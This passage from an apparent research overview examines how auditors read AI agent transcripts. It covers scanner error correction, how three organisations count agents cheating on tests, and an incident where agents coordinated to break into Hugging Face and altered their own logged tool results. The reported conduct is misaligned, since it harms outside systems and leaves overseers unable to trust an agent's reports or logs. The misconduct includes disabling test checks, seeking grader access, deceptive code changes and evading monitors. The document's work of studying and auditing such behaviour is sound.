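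A tuned version of the method gives the scanner's labels less weight when they are less informative. In this case, the best weight is about 0.07, where 1 is full weight, and the estimate is barely more precise than one based on the expert labels alone. The scanner's labels are much more useful when the behaviour is common and the scanner is accurate. If half of all runs contained the behaviour and the scanner were as accurate as GPT-5.4 was at detecting guessing, combining its labels with 500 expert labels would give an estimate as precise as one from about 1,240 expert labels alone.

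For rare behaviour, scanners are more useful for deciding what experts should read. Design-based supervised learning allows experts to read some transcripts with higher probability than others. In its simplest form, it corrects the scanner's label for each transcript that an expert reads:

corrected label = scanner's label + (expert's label − scanner's label) ÷ probability of selection

All other transcripts keep the scanner's label, and the estimated rate is the average of all the labels. According to Baumann and colleagues, this works even if the scanner's labels are badly biased, as long as the auditor knows every transcript's probability of selection and none is too close to zero. If people check only the flagged transcripts, the unflagged ones have zero probability of selection, and the auditor can't estimate how many cases the scanner missed.

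In the example above, experts could read 250 flagged and 250 unflagged runs. They would find about 22 cases instead of 10, and the standard error would fall from 0.6 to 0.5 points. The gain in precision is modest, but the extra confirmed cases would also help experts estimate sensitivity and understand how the agent hard-codes.

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced the method and tested it on 18 text-classification tasks. The estimates had little bias, and the confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. The method was designed for a fixed collection of documents and depends on accurate expert labels. If graders have anchored on the scanner's output, the correction will reproduce their mistakes.

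Deployed agents continually produce new transcripts, and an auditor may want to stop labelling as soon as the answer is clear. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents confidence intervals that remain valid however often the auditor checks them. In a test on news headlines, 55% of which were misinformation, the method needed 616 human labels to produce an interval 10 percentage points wide, while the best alternative needed 742. An auditor who chose the sample size in advance and checked the result only once would need about 380 human labels from an ordinary random sample to get an interval of the same width.

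### Inconsistent reasoning and very long runs

Researchers can also test a scanner on errors they have planted. Santano (2026) did this in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* with a scanner that looks for reasoning that doesn't fit the answer. In one test case, a model controlling a warehouse robot reasoned that it should ignore a shutdown command, and Santano changed its answer to one that accepted the command.

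Using Claude Opus 4.6, the scanner found 71% of the inconsistencies in 60 labelled transcripts, and 96% of its flags were right. It did not correctly label any of the examples in which the reasoning contradicted itself. With the same prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 found 63% of the inconsistencies and DeepSeek V4 Flash found 39%. Santano refined the scanner and chose its model using these same transcripts, so its accuracy on new ones is probably lower.

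Santano then ran the scanner on unedited transcripts from several safety tests, where it flagged between 0% and 26% of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate, mostly because its reasoning seemed too thin to support its answers, but its transcripts contained only summaries of that reasoning. The log of one flagged DeepSeek V4 Pro run contained no reasoning at all. Flags like these may reflect what the provider disclosed rather than how the model reasoned.

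Very long runs make it harder to tell what a scanner has missed. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a package, built on Inspect Scout, that arranges a run on a timeline. Ordinary software extracts recorded events, such as messages from people and the launch of sub-agents (helpers that the main agent delegates work to). A language model labels what the agent was doing at each point, and a reviewer can trace every label back to the text.

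The researchers demonstrated Transect on a run of 13 million tokens in which an agent wrote a machine-learning paper. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, with up to three outputs on either side as context. All five labels agreed for about 82% of the outputs, so the labels were fairly stable, but there were no human labels to check them against. The agent also ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and Dubois and colleagues warn that models sometimes favour their own outputs when grading.

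Only two of the 580 outputs were labelled as forming hypotheses, which suggests the agent spent little effort on new ideas. But each output could have only one main label, so a hypothesis in the middle of a long debugging message would not be counted. Sub-agents accounted for 89% of the tokens, and by default Transect labels them by their instructions rather than by what they did. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behaviour was absent. To strengthen that evidence, experts would have to read a random sample of the other 578 outputs and count the hypotheses the scanner missed.

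## Counting how often agents cheat

Correcting a scanner's errors only helps if people agree on what the scanner should find. Three organisations outside the AI companies publish figures on how often agents cheat: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI and the security start-up Gray Swan. Each defines cheating differently. Earlier studies had used transcripts for the simpler purpose of checking whether agents' test scores could be trusted.

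### Pass rates that the transcripts overturned

In AISI's study of 6,390 transcripts, each model had ten attempts at every hacking exercise, and the headline score was the share of exercises it solved at least once. About 30% of one model's transcripts were unusually long, at around 800 messages, and AISI found that 95% of the model's messages in them were refusals. The model typically sent these through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The refusals counted as failures, so AISI could not say whether the model was able to solve those exercises.

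The model seems to have refused some exercises far more than others. AISI also examined attempts at ten exercises that no model had solved, and in seven of them this model hardly used its ordinary tools. Evenly spread refusals would still have left about seven real attempts at each exercise and made the model's score only somewhat too low, but if it refused an exercise every time, the score for that exercise measured only the refusal. Counting messages was enough to reveal the problem.

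The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) showed that benchmark scores can make agents look better than they are. The researchers ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and inspected logs with Docent, a tool that uses language models to search transcripts for patterns. Some agents had looked for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task, so a pass would not have shown that they had the skill being tested. Others misused credit cards while booking flights, which a pass rate would not reveal.

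METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an early attempt to find cheating systematically. METR had a language model flag suspicious runs, but it raised so many false alarms that people had to read every flagged run. In three groups of tasks, METR also read all the runs of any model that had got a high score by cheating. This turned up far more cheating than checking only the high-scoring runs, because many attempts to cheat fail.

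Reading transcripts has since become a routine part of testing, and AISI now reviews them by hand for all its published capability results. Some newer tests need less reading. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in coding tasks and uses software to detect when an agent takes one. This gives a reliable count of how often agents take the planted shortcuts, but not of how often they take others they find.

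### CAISI: cheating that spoils a measurement

In late 2025, CAISI searched the logs of its past evaluations for cheating. CAISI says a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the task works in practice, and so "subverts the validity of the measurement". As CAISI's *Background* explains, this depends on the evaluator's intent, not on whether the model broke a stated rule or should have known better.

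The definition covers two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, an agent gets information that improperly reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task, as the invoice agent did.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a codebook that lists the known ways to cheat on each benchmark, with examples of what to include and exclude, plus an "other" category. Three language models read each transcript together with the official solution and rated their confidence in each label from 1 to 10. CAISI reported the cases where their average confidence was at least 5.

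According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the team refined the rubric over several rounds. It started with overzealous reviewers, which might flag any internet search, then narrowed the criteria after reading what the reviewers had flagged. The team took disagreement among the three models as a sign that a rule was unclear.

Some of the agents' own instructions were unclear too. In CVE-Bench, agents have to attack a server through one particular vulnerability. The old instructions told them not to look up any information about it, although CAISI thought it reasonable to download the server's source code, as human researchers often do. The new instructions allow downloading the source code but forbid looking up analyses of the vulnerability, and they count causing the required effect by any other means as a failure. After such changes, the reviewer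 models raised fewer false alarms.

CAISI gives these shares of logs in which an agent passed by cheating:

| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | Finding published answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looking up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks or writing code for the tests | 0.2% |
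| CVE-Bench, internal version | Disrupting the server without the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

People confirmed each of these successes, so the figures are lower bounds. They don't include an estimate of how many successes the reviewer models missed.

The averages also hide differences between models. CAISI ran five models once on each of 498 SWE-bench tasks, and all five known cases of disabled checks or test-specific code came from OpenAI's o4-mini, a rate of about 1% for that model.

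Failed attempts to cheat, which the 0.3% excludes, were much more common. Every model guessed at the answer to at least one Cybench exercise, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess succeeded.

### AISI: attempts to go out of bounds

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as doing something outside the task's scope, or something the rules explicitly forbid, to reach the goal by a route that the task should not permit. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, and the report counts attempts whether or not they succeed.

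The sample came from hacking exercises in which agents search a simulated environment for a hidden string of characters. Nobody prompted the agents to cheat. A language-model monitor labelled whole runs and single actions. The researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much cheating it missed by testing it on examples that people had found.

Every model tried to cheat in some of its runs. Agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not their target, or probed the testing software for the answer. In one exercise that a configuration error had made impossible, an agent ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

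When AISI asked the models about their conduct afterwards, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said it was allowed. They may have honestly misunderstood the rules, but auditors still can't rely on an agent's own account.

AISI calls its rates lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. They probably are, but false alarms raise the rates, so they are lower bounds only if the monitor misses more cases than it wrongly flags. CAISI's figures avoid this problem because people checked each success.

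The estimate of missed cases may also be too low, because people reading transcripts by hand are more likely to find obvious cheating than subtle cheating. A monitor that catches most of the cases they find may still miss many others.

### Gray Swan: shortcuts in ordinary tasks

In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of safety tests. It measures how often agents from 20 models "cheat to complete ordinary tasks". The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios.

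The scenarios cover 11 environments, and agents attempt each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and filed no report. Many people would call this reckless rather than cheating.

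| Model or group | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores is far too large to be noise, but the differences among the low scores are less certain. GPT-6.2 Astra would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A model that always cheated in just one scenario would score 4%, so adding or removing one scenario could change the order. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

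Neither the tracker's front page nor Faisal's account reports an error rate for the labels or how often people agreed with them. Even a few wrong labels would matter for the scores near zero. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

### The same run under three definitions

Suppose an agent has to recover a secret string by breaking into a program. The test's designers accidentally left the string in a configuration file, in a folder that the agent is allowed to use. The agent opens the file and submits the string, and the test records a pass.

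In a similar case at CAISI, agents found a Cybench answer in a configuration file that they could technically open. CAISI lists this as solution contamination, because passing that way did not demonstrate hacking skill. Under AISI's definition, the agents probably did not cheat, because they stayed within the task's scope and broke no rule. Under Gray Swan's definition, they did not tamper with the scoring or cross a boundary, so whether they cheated depends on whether reading the file undermined the goal. It did if the goal was to test the agents, but not if it was to recover a string that an employee had lost.

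Small changes to the story change the verdicts again. These are the most natural readings of the published definitions:

| What happened | CAISI | AISI | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule covered the file, and the agent passed | Cheating | Probably not cheating | Depends on the goal |
| A rule forbade using the file, and the agent passed | Cheating | Cheating | Cheating |
| A rule forbade using the file, and the string was out of date, so the agent failed | Attempt, which the published rate leaves out | Cheating | Probably cheating |

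*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) checked a language-model judge against human reviewers on programming tasks and found it highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous. The file case is ambiguous because people want to know different things, so a better scanner would not settle it. Someone who wants to know whether to believe the test score should use CAISI's definition, and someone who wants to know whether the agent respects limits should use AISI's.

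### What can be compared

The definition of cheating can change the measured rate as much as a poor scanner can. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 runs, agents break a rule and pass 10 times, break a rule and fail 60 times, and pass 30 times with a leaked answer that no rule covers. CAISI's published measure would include the first and third groups, giving a rate of 4%, while AISI's would include the first and second, giving 7%. The two would agree on 91% of the runs, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only 0.13, even if both organisations applied their definitions perfectly.

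Cheating rates can also have different denominators. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and found that 37.1% of passes involved cheating, which it contrasts with CAISI's 0.3%. But CAISI's figure is a share of all runs, including failures. On average, the models passed 41.5% of their runs and solved 26.1% without cheating, so cheated passes made up 15.4% of all runs. That is about 50 times CAISI's rate, whereas comparing the published percentages directly gives a ratio of more than 120.

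Newer models and different test conditions may explain much of the remaining difference. In Kouremetis's experiment, stricter instructions reduced the models' propensity to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. Internet access also matters, since agents can't look up a published answer offline. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, and discovered this only by reading the transcripts they had posted. It has since moved its coding tests offline.

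So the three sets of figures can't be combined into one ranking, and they can't show whether cheating has risen or fallen since 2025. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that modern agents "often cheat". That describes Gray Swan's lowest-ranked models, but it hardly fits CAISI's counts of successful cheating on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified.

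Comparisons between models are more reliable within AISI's tests or within Gray Swan's, because each applied one procedure to many models. CAISI warns that its data are less suitable for such comparisons, since it did not run the same models on every benchmark and varied how many times it repeated the tasks.

We can also be fairly confident that agents from several developers cheat, since this holds under every definition. It is much less clear whether more capable models cheat more. CAISI cites an experiment with deliberately impossible tasks in which more capable models generally cheated more. AISI saw no clear trend and attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models. In Gray Swan's tests, some of the most capable models cheated least.

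The three organisations could find out how much the definitions matter by all labelling the same transcripts. They would need to share the transcripts, or at least a representative subset. CAISI recommends sharing them and cites SWE-bench, whose public logs let others work out how far one loophole had affected the leaderboard.

### Whether tests represent deployment

These figures may not show how often agents cheat when they work for customers, because evaluators may choose tasks with tempting shortcuts and models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

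The rate also depends heavily on an agent's surroundings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheating accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that runs agents in teams could therefore see far more cheating than a test of single agents would predict.

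The objection does little to weaken CAISI's figures, which are about whether test scores are valid, not about deployment. But it is a good reason not to treat Gray Swan's 0.8% or 62.8% as a forecast of how often agents will cheat in deployment.

A test can show which shortcuts an agent takes when it encounters them, and a customer can then judge how often its own work offers them. Suppose two agents each cheat in 4% of their runs across 25 scenarios. The first always cheats in one scenario and never in the others, while the second cheats in 4% of its runs in every scenario. If 40% of a company's work resembles that one scenario, the first agent would cheat in 40% of its jobs and the second in 4%. Gray Swan publishes its results for each environment, so customers can give more weight to the environments that resemble their own work. This calculation still assumes that agents behave the same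 way on real tasks as on test tasks.

Gray Swan also argues that cheating on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems when the stakes are higher (Cawley, 2026). Faisal mentions some support for this from Anthropic's research, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But that research doesn't show that a model with a low score in Gray Swan's scenarios will behave well elsewhere.

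Users report similar behaviour outside tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. A language model sorted them into categories, labelling 217 as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the complaints, and like other runs that users choose to share, they can't be used to calculate how often agents cheat.

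Collections of incidents can also mislead because an agent that erases the evidence is much less likely to appear in them. The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 25 of its cases that involved both overreach and deception, but it includes none in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs.

To test directly whether test scores predict how often agents cheat at work, an auditor would need a random sample of customers' transcripts, which only developers and their customers can supply. The auditor would label them with the same codebook as the tests, then check whether the models that cheated most in testing also cheated most at work.

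## Outside investigators and the Hugging Face hacking incident

Developers sometimes give outsiders transcripts after something has gone wrong. OpenAI did so in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what the investigators learned from about 1,300 transcripts. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, joined them on contract.

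The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent attacks a program through one specified weakness to retrieve a hidden string. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July and meant each to work alone, but about 1,200 found they could leave each other messages on a shared server. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, largely about ways to cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that reached the company's production servers on 11 July and ended two days later, when Hugging Face shut them out.

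### Three visits and two sets of transcripts

OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. The agreement left out how training had produced the behaviour and how well OpenAI had responded. The investigators took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The investigators had planned a single two-day visit. OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts, then 200 more, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. All the transcripts included the agents' raw chain of thought. The investigators told OpenAI that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, partly because they didn't know how complete the set was.

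On a second visit, the investigators found a way to measure how much of the relevant activity their set of transcripts covered. They drew 100 messages at random from their copy of the message board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the matching transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

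For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time OpenAI selected every ExploitGym run between 7 and 13 July whose transcript contained the message board's name. The investigators repeated their test on 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them and the likely author of six of the other seven. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. The test alone doesn't quite support that, because 99 successes in 100 are compatible with a true figure as low as 94.6%, but the set was clearly close to complete.

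The additional transcripts changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had altered parts of their own transcripts. They would have missed this if they had published after the first visit, as originally planned.

### What a selected sample can prove

One authentic transcript is enough to prove that an agent did something. The first 285 transcripts could therefore establish, however OpenAI chose them, that agents attacked Hugging Face, that they worked together, and that some of them wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

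How the transcripts were selected matters a great deal for any claim about how common the behaviour was. A search for signs of intrusion mostly finds agents that intruded. One agent read about the attack, judged it malicious and decided to stay out, but agents like that leave fewer signs and are more likely to be missing from the sample. The selection could therefore make the model look worse than it was. If a developer left out its most embarrassing runs, the bias would go the other way, and an outsider who saw only the chosen transcripts couldn't tell which had happened.

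Even with the larger set, investigators can calculate only some participation rates. About 58% of the agents on the board joined the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that had already been active there for at least four hours when the attack began. The share of all agents that joined is unknown because OpenAI disclosed only that there were tens of thousands. The 700 attackers would be 3.5% of 20,000 agents, or 1.4% of 50,000. Neither figure would show how willing the other agents were to join, since most of them never found the board and so never had the chance.

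OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This is good evidence that impossible tasks drove agents to the board, but finding it required a full list of tasks, including those the agents didn't discuss.

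The investigators searched all their transcripts for agents that tried to alert a human. They found between three and six that considered it and none that tried. The transcripts cover only agents that used the board, so one of the many thousands of other agents could have tried. The search may also have missed cases, since nobody measured what share of such cases it catches.

### A language model as the reader

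Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. It scanned every transcript twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, helping other agents or deceiving people. It listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Agents built on the same model then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, and wrote up their findings in well over a thousand pages. The investigators read many of the board's messages themselves, but they mostly read the parts of transcripts that these agents had pointed out.

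Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that this was unreliable. One of their agents overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacker proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as routine diagnostics, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

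GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they think they might not have noticed if it had. A model from another developer, given the same instructions and a random sample of the same text, would have been a useful check on both problems.

Finding a model that will help analyze a hacking incident can be difficult. The investigators' requests set off OpenAI's anti-hacking filters until the company gave them a version without the filters. Hugging Face had a similar problem in its own investigation of the attack, and The Record reports that it turned to an open-weight model running on its own machines.

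Several of the published numbers depend heavily on definitions. One scan found that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier scans with looser criteria found about 50%. The figure of 700 attackers includes agents that did anything clearly meant to help the attack, such as searching the internet for exposed Hugging Face passwords. Counting only agents that entered Hugging Face's systems would give a smaller number.

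The investigators did not publish error rates for these scans, or any measure of agreement between the model and human readers. They did validate some other parts of the work, including their estimates of when actions took place. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from the points where the transcripts happened to show the time. When they hid a known time and estimated it from the others, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

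Other researchers can't repeat the analysis, because the transcripts are not public. OpenAI also limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators' private version had over 100, so they had to paraphrase or drop the rest. They say the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

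### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped its data would show them how they were being graded. OpenAI's account is that they "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the hidden string for any task, but they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and fail them if they had not obtained it in the intended way. In fact, OpenAI was not checking how they got the string.

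The main evidence is a set of labels for 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several motives:

| Motive found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
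| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the grader for about 60 and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail, and they often found the two leading motives hard to separate. An agent might want another agent's records to find the solution or to see how the grader had judged them. The 100 agents also joined after others had already got into some of Hugging Face's files, so their motives may have differed from those of the agents that started the attack.

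OpenAI's description is therefore incomplete, but not clearly wrong. The investigators' account fits the rest of the evidence better, because agents that already had the string kept working on ways to deceive the grader. This argument is based on the agents' actions as well as their written reasoning, which may not fully reflect what drives a model.

Changing the situation and running the model again is a stronger test of motive. The investigators couldn't do this with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. Anthropic did it after Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real system during a test that the model had been told was a simulation. Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the system was real, then let the model continue. Claude acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions, so its belief in the simulation can't be the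 whole explanation. Anthropic published that transcript, so outsiders can examine it.

The evidence for coordination is better than the evidence for motives, because the investigators could trace messages on the board from one agent to another. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could only help the others. It is less clear how much the coordination achieved. The agents did not find a general way to deceive the grader before the period ended, and the investigators suspect that the model exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were.

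### Tool results that agents had altered

In this incident, some agents changed the tool results in their transcripts, which auditors usually have good reason to trust because ordinary software writes them. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain tool calls where the log does not match what happened. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST".

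All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to recognise. The agents' preparations were visible earlier in the log, and the agents often wrote in their reasoning that the experiment had worked. An auditor with only the tool calls and results would have found the cases harder to recognise. The investigators' first scan for deception missed the practice entirely, and the later scan that counted the 96 cases missed at least one known example. More skilful alterations would be harder to find, so 7% is a minimum.

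OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. This is hard to reconcile with the altered results in the transcripts it gave the investigators. OpenAI may have meant a different set of logs, or only attempts to delete earlier entries, which the investigators also never saw succeed. The investigators had not read OpenAI's report before both came out on 26 August, and neither report resolves the discrepancy.

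Transcripts can also lose material by accident. The agents' working environments sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased recent entries from the log. One agent found messages on the board that it had written but couldn't remember sending. The investigators estimate that resets erased the record of 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

### Checking a log against someone else's

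Other auditors could copy the test with 100 random messages if they have two records of the same events. The share of entries in the first record that also appear in the second estimates how complete the second is.

The estimate's reliability depends on how independent the two records are, and both came from OpenAI. If someone had removed both an agent's transcript and its messages, the test would not have detected it. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the server that held it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents made important changes to the board, but they can't exclude it.

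Hugging Face's logs would make a better comparison. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that the company recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents. An auditor could draw 200 of these at random and look for them in OpenAI's transcripts. If 190 were there, the transcripts would cover about 95% of what the agents did at Hugging Face. The auditor could also check the transcripts against Hugging Face's server records to find altered tool results. This works only for actions that reach another organisation's systems. For the rest, a developer could send an outside body a digital fingerprint of every log as soon as the run ends, before anyone knows which logs will matter. An auditor could then detect later changes and deletions, but not changes that an agent made during the run.

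The record is weakest before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the server. OpenAI says the replacement wiped the earlier messages, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. But OpenAI also says in its report that it preserved the old server's storage, so the earlier messages may still exist.

The two reports mostly agree where they overlap. The investigators' estimated times for three important steps in the attack are within about seven minutes of the times in OpenAI's table. The reports differ on some details. For example, the investigators write that an agent found two working Hugging Face passwords on 10 July, while OpenAI counts 14.

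OpenAI could also study how the main model had learned to behave this way, which the investigators could not. It used language models to review the reasoning in millions of past runs. In training runs that contributed to the model, cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common, and some of this behaviour had earned rewards. The findings are plausible and important, but outsiders have to take them on trust. OpenAI gives no error rates for the language models' labels, and its chart of probing covers only "some part of training".

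### Evidence that only the reviewer sees

Reviewers of a developer's written claims face a different version of this problem. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, using an unredacted version that was not public. METR also reviewed a revision it received on 3 March, before Anthropic had updated the public version. It said it would publish another review if changes to the public text materially affected its opinions.

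Outside reviews like METR's give the public better information than the developer's report alone. But readers of the public version can't check how much METR's judgment depends on the redacted passages, or whether those passages support it. A second reviewer with the same access could at least show whether the judgment is repeatable.

### Logs that nobody read in time

A complete and authentic log is of little use to the victim if people read it too late. An agent first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, after an alert about its own systems, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. By then, Hugging Face had shut the agents out and announced the break-in. OpenAI made the connection partly by comparing records with Hugging Face. It asked about passwords that OpenAI's agents had collected, and Hugging Face had already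 replaced two of them.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. Around 26 May, a team there saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and staff correctly traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Better scanners would not have helped with that decision. OpenAI has since said that staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

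On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company's website in four separate runs. If these runs came one after another, someone who read the first log promptly could have prevented the other three. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 also includes an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

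Companies can search very large numbers of old logs once they know what to look for. Axios reported that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests. A later search covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web. At that scale, a scanner that wrongly flagged one transcript in 10,000 would produce about 48,000 false alarms. Developers have to make their scanners very strict or use more software to check the flags, and either choice can make them miss real cases.

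Both companies now put more effort into catching problems as they happen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an action if a model seems to be trying to escape from a test, then ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads the agents' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may well be true, but OpenAI improved its methods after studying this incident. To learn how well the monitor would detect a new incident, an auditor would need to test it on incidents its developers had not seen, and count how often it raises an alarm on an ordinary day.

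## Reasoning that never reaches the transcript

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can work only if the agent writes its reasoning down. Suppose the invoice agent decides to hard-code the answer without writing that down. Its log would go straight from the failing test to the edit. A careful reader would still find the special rule for one order number, but could no longer tell whether it was a deliberate shortcut or a clumsy repair. A better scanner would not help, because the reasoning is not in the log.

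UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for how well monitors can catch a system. Under both definitions, monitorability depends on the model as well as the monitor, so a scanner that does well on one model's transcripts may do badly on its successor's.

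Losing the reasoning would matter a great deal, because monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone (OpenAI, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*). In May 2026, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews and concluded that existing oversight methods largely worked, but identified more than twenty ways they could degrade. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues were reporting in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitorability depends on had weakened, some faster than they had anticipated.

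### Why hard problems need written steps

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies, AISI and other organisations, explains why models write out their reasoning. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which compute each token by passing information up through a fixed stack of layers. Information can't travel back down the stack, so a model can take only a limited number of dependent steps before it writes something. Each token it writes goes back in at the bottom of the stack, where the model can build on it, so the written reasoning serves as working memory.

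Suppose, for simplicity, that a model has 100 layers and each does one step of a calculation. If a calculation has 300 steps, each depending on the one before, the model can't finish it in a single pass. It has to write down intermediate results at least twice.

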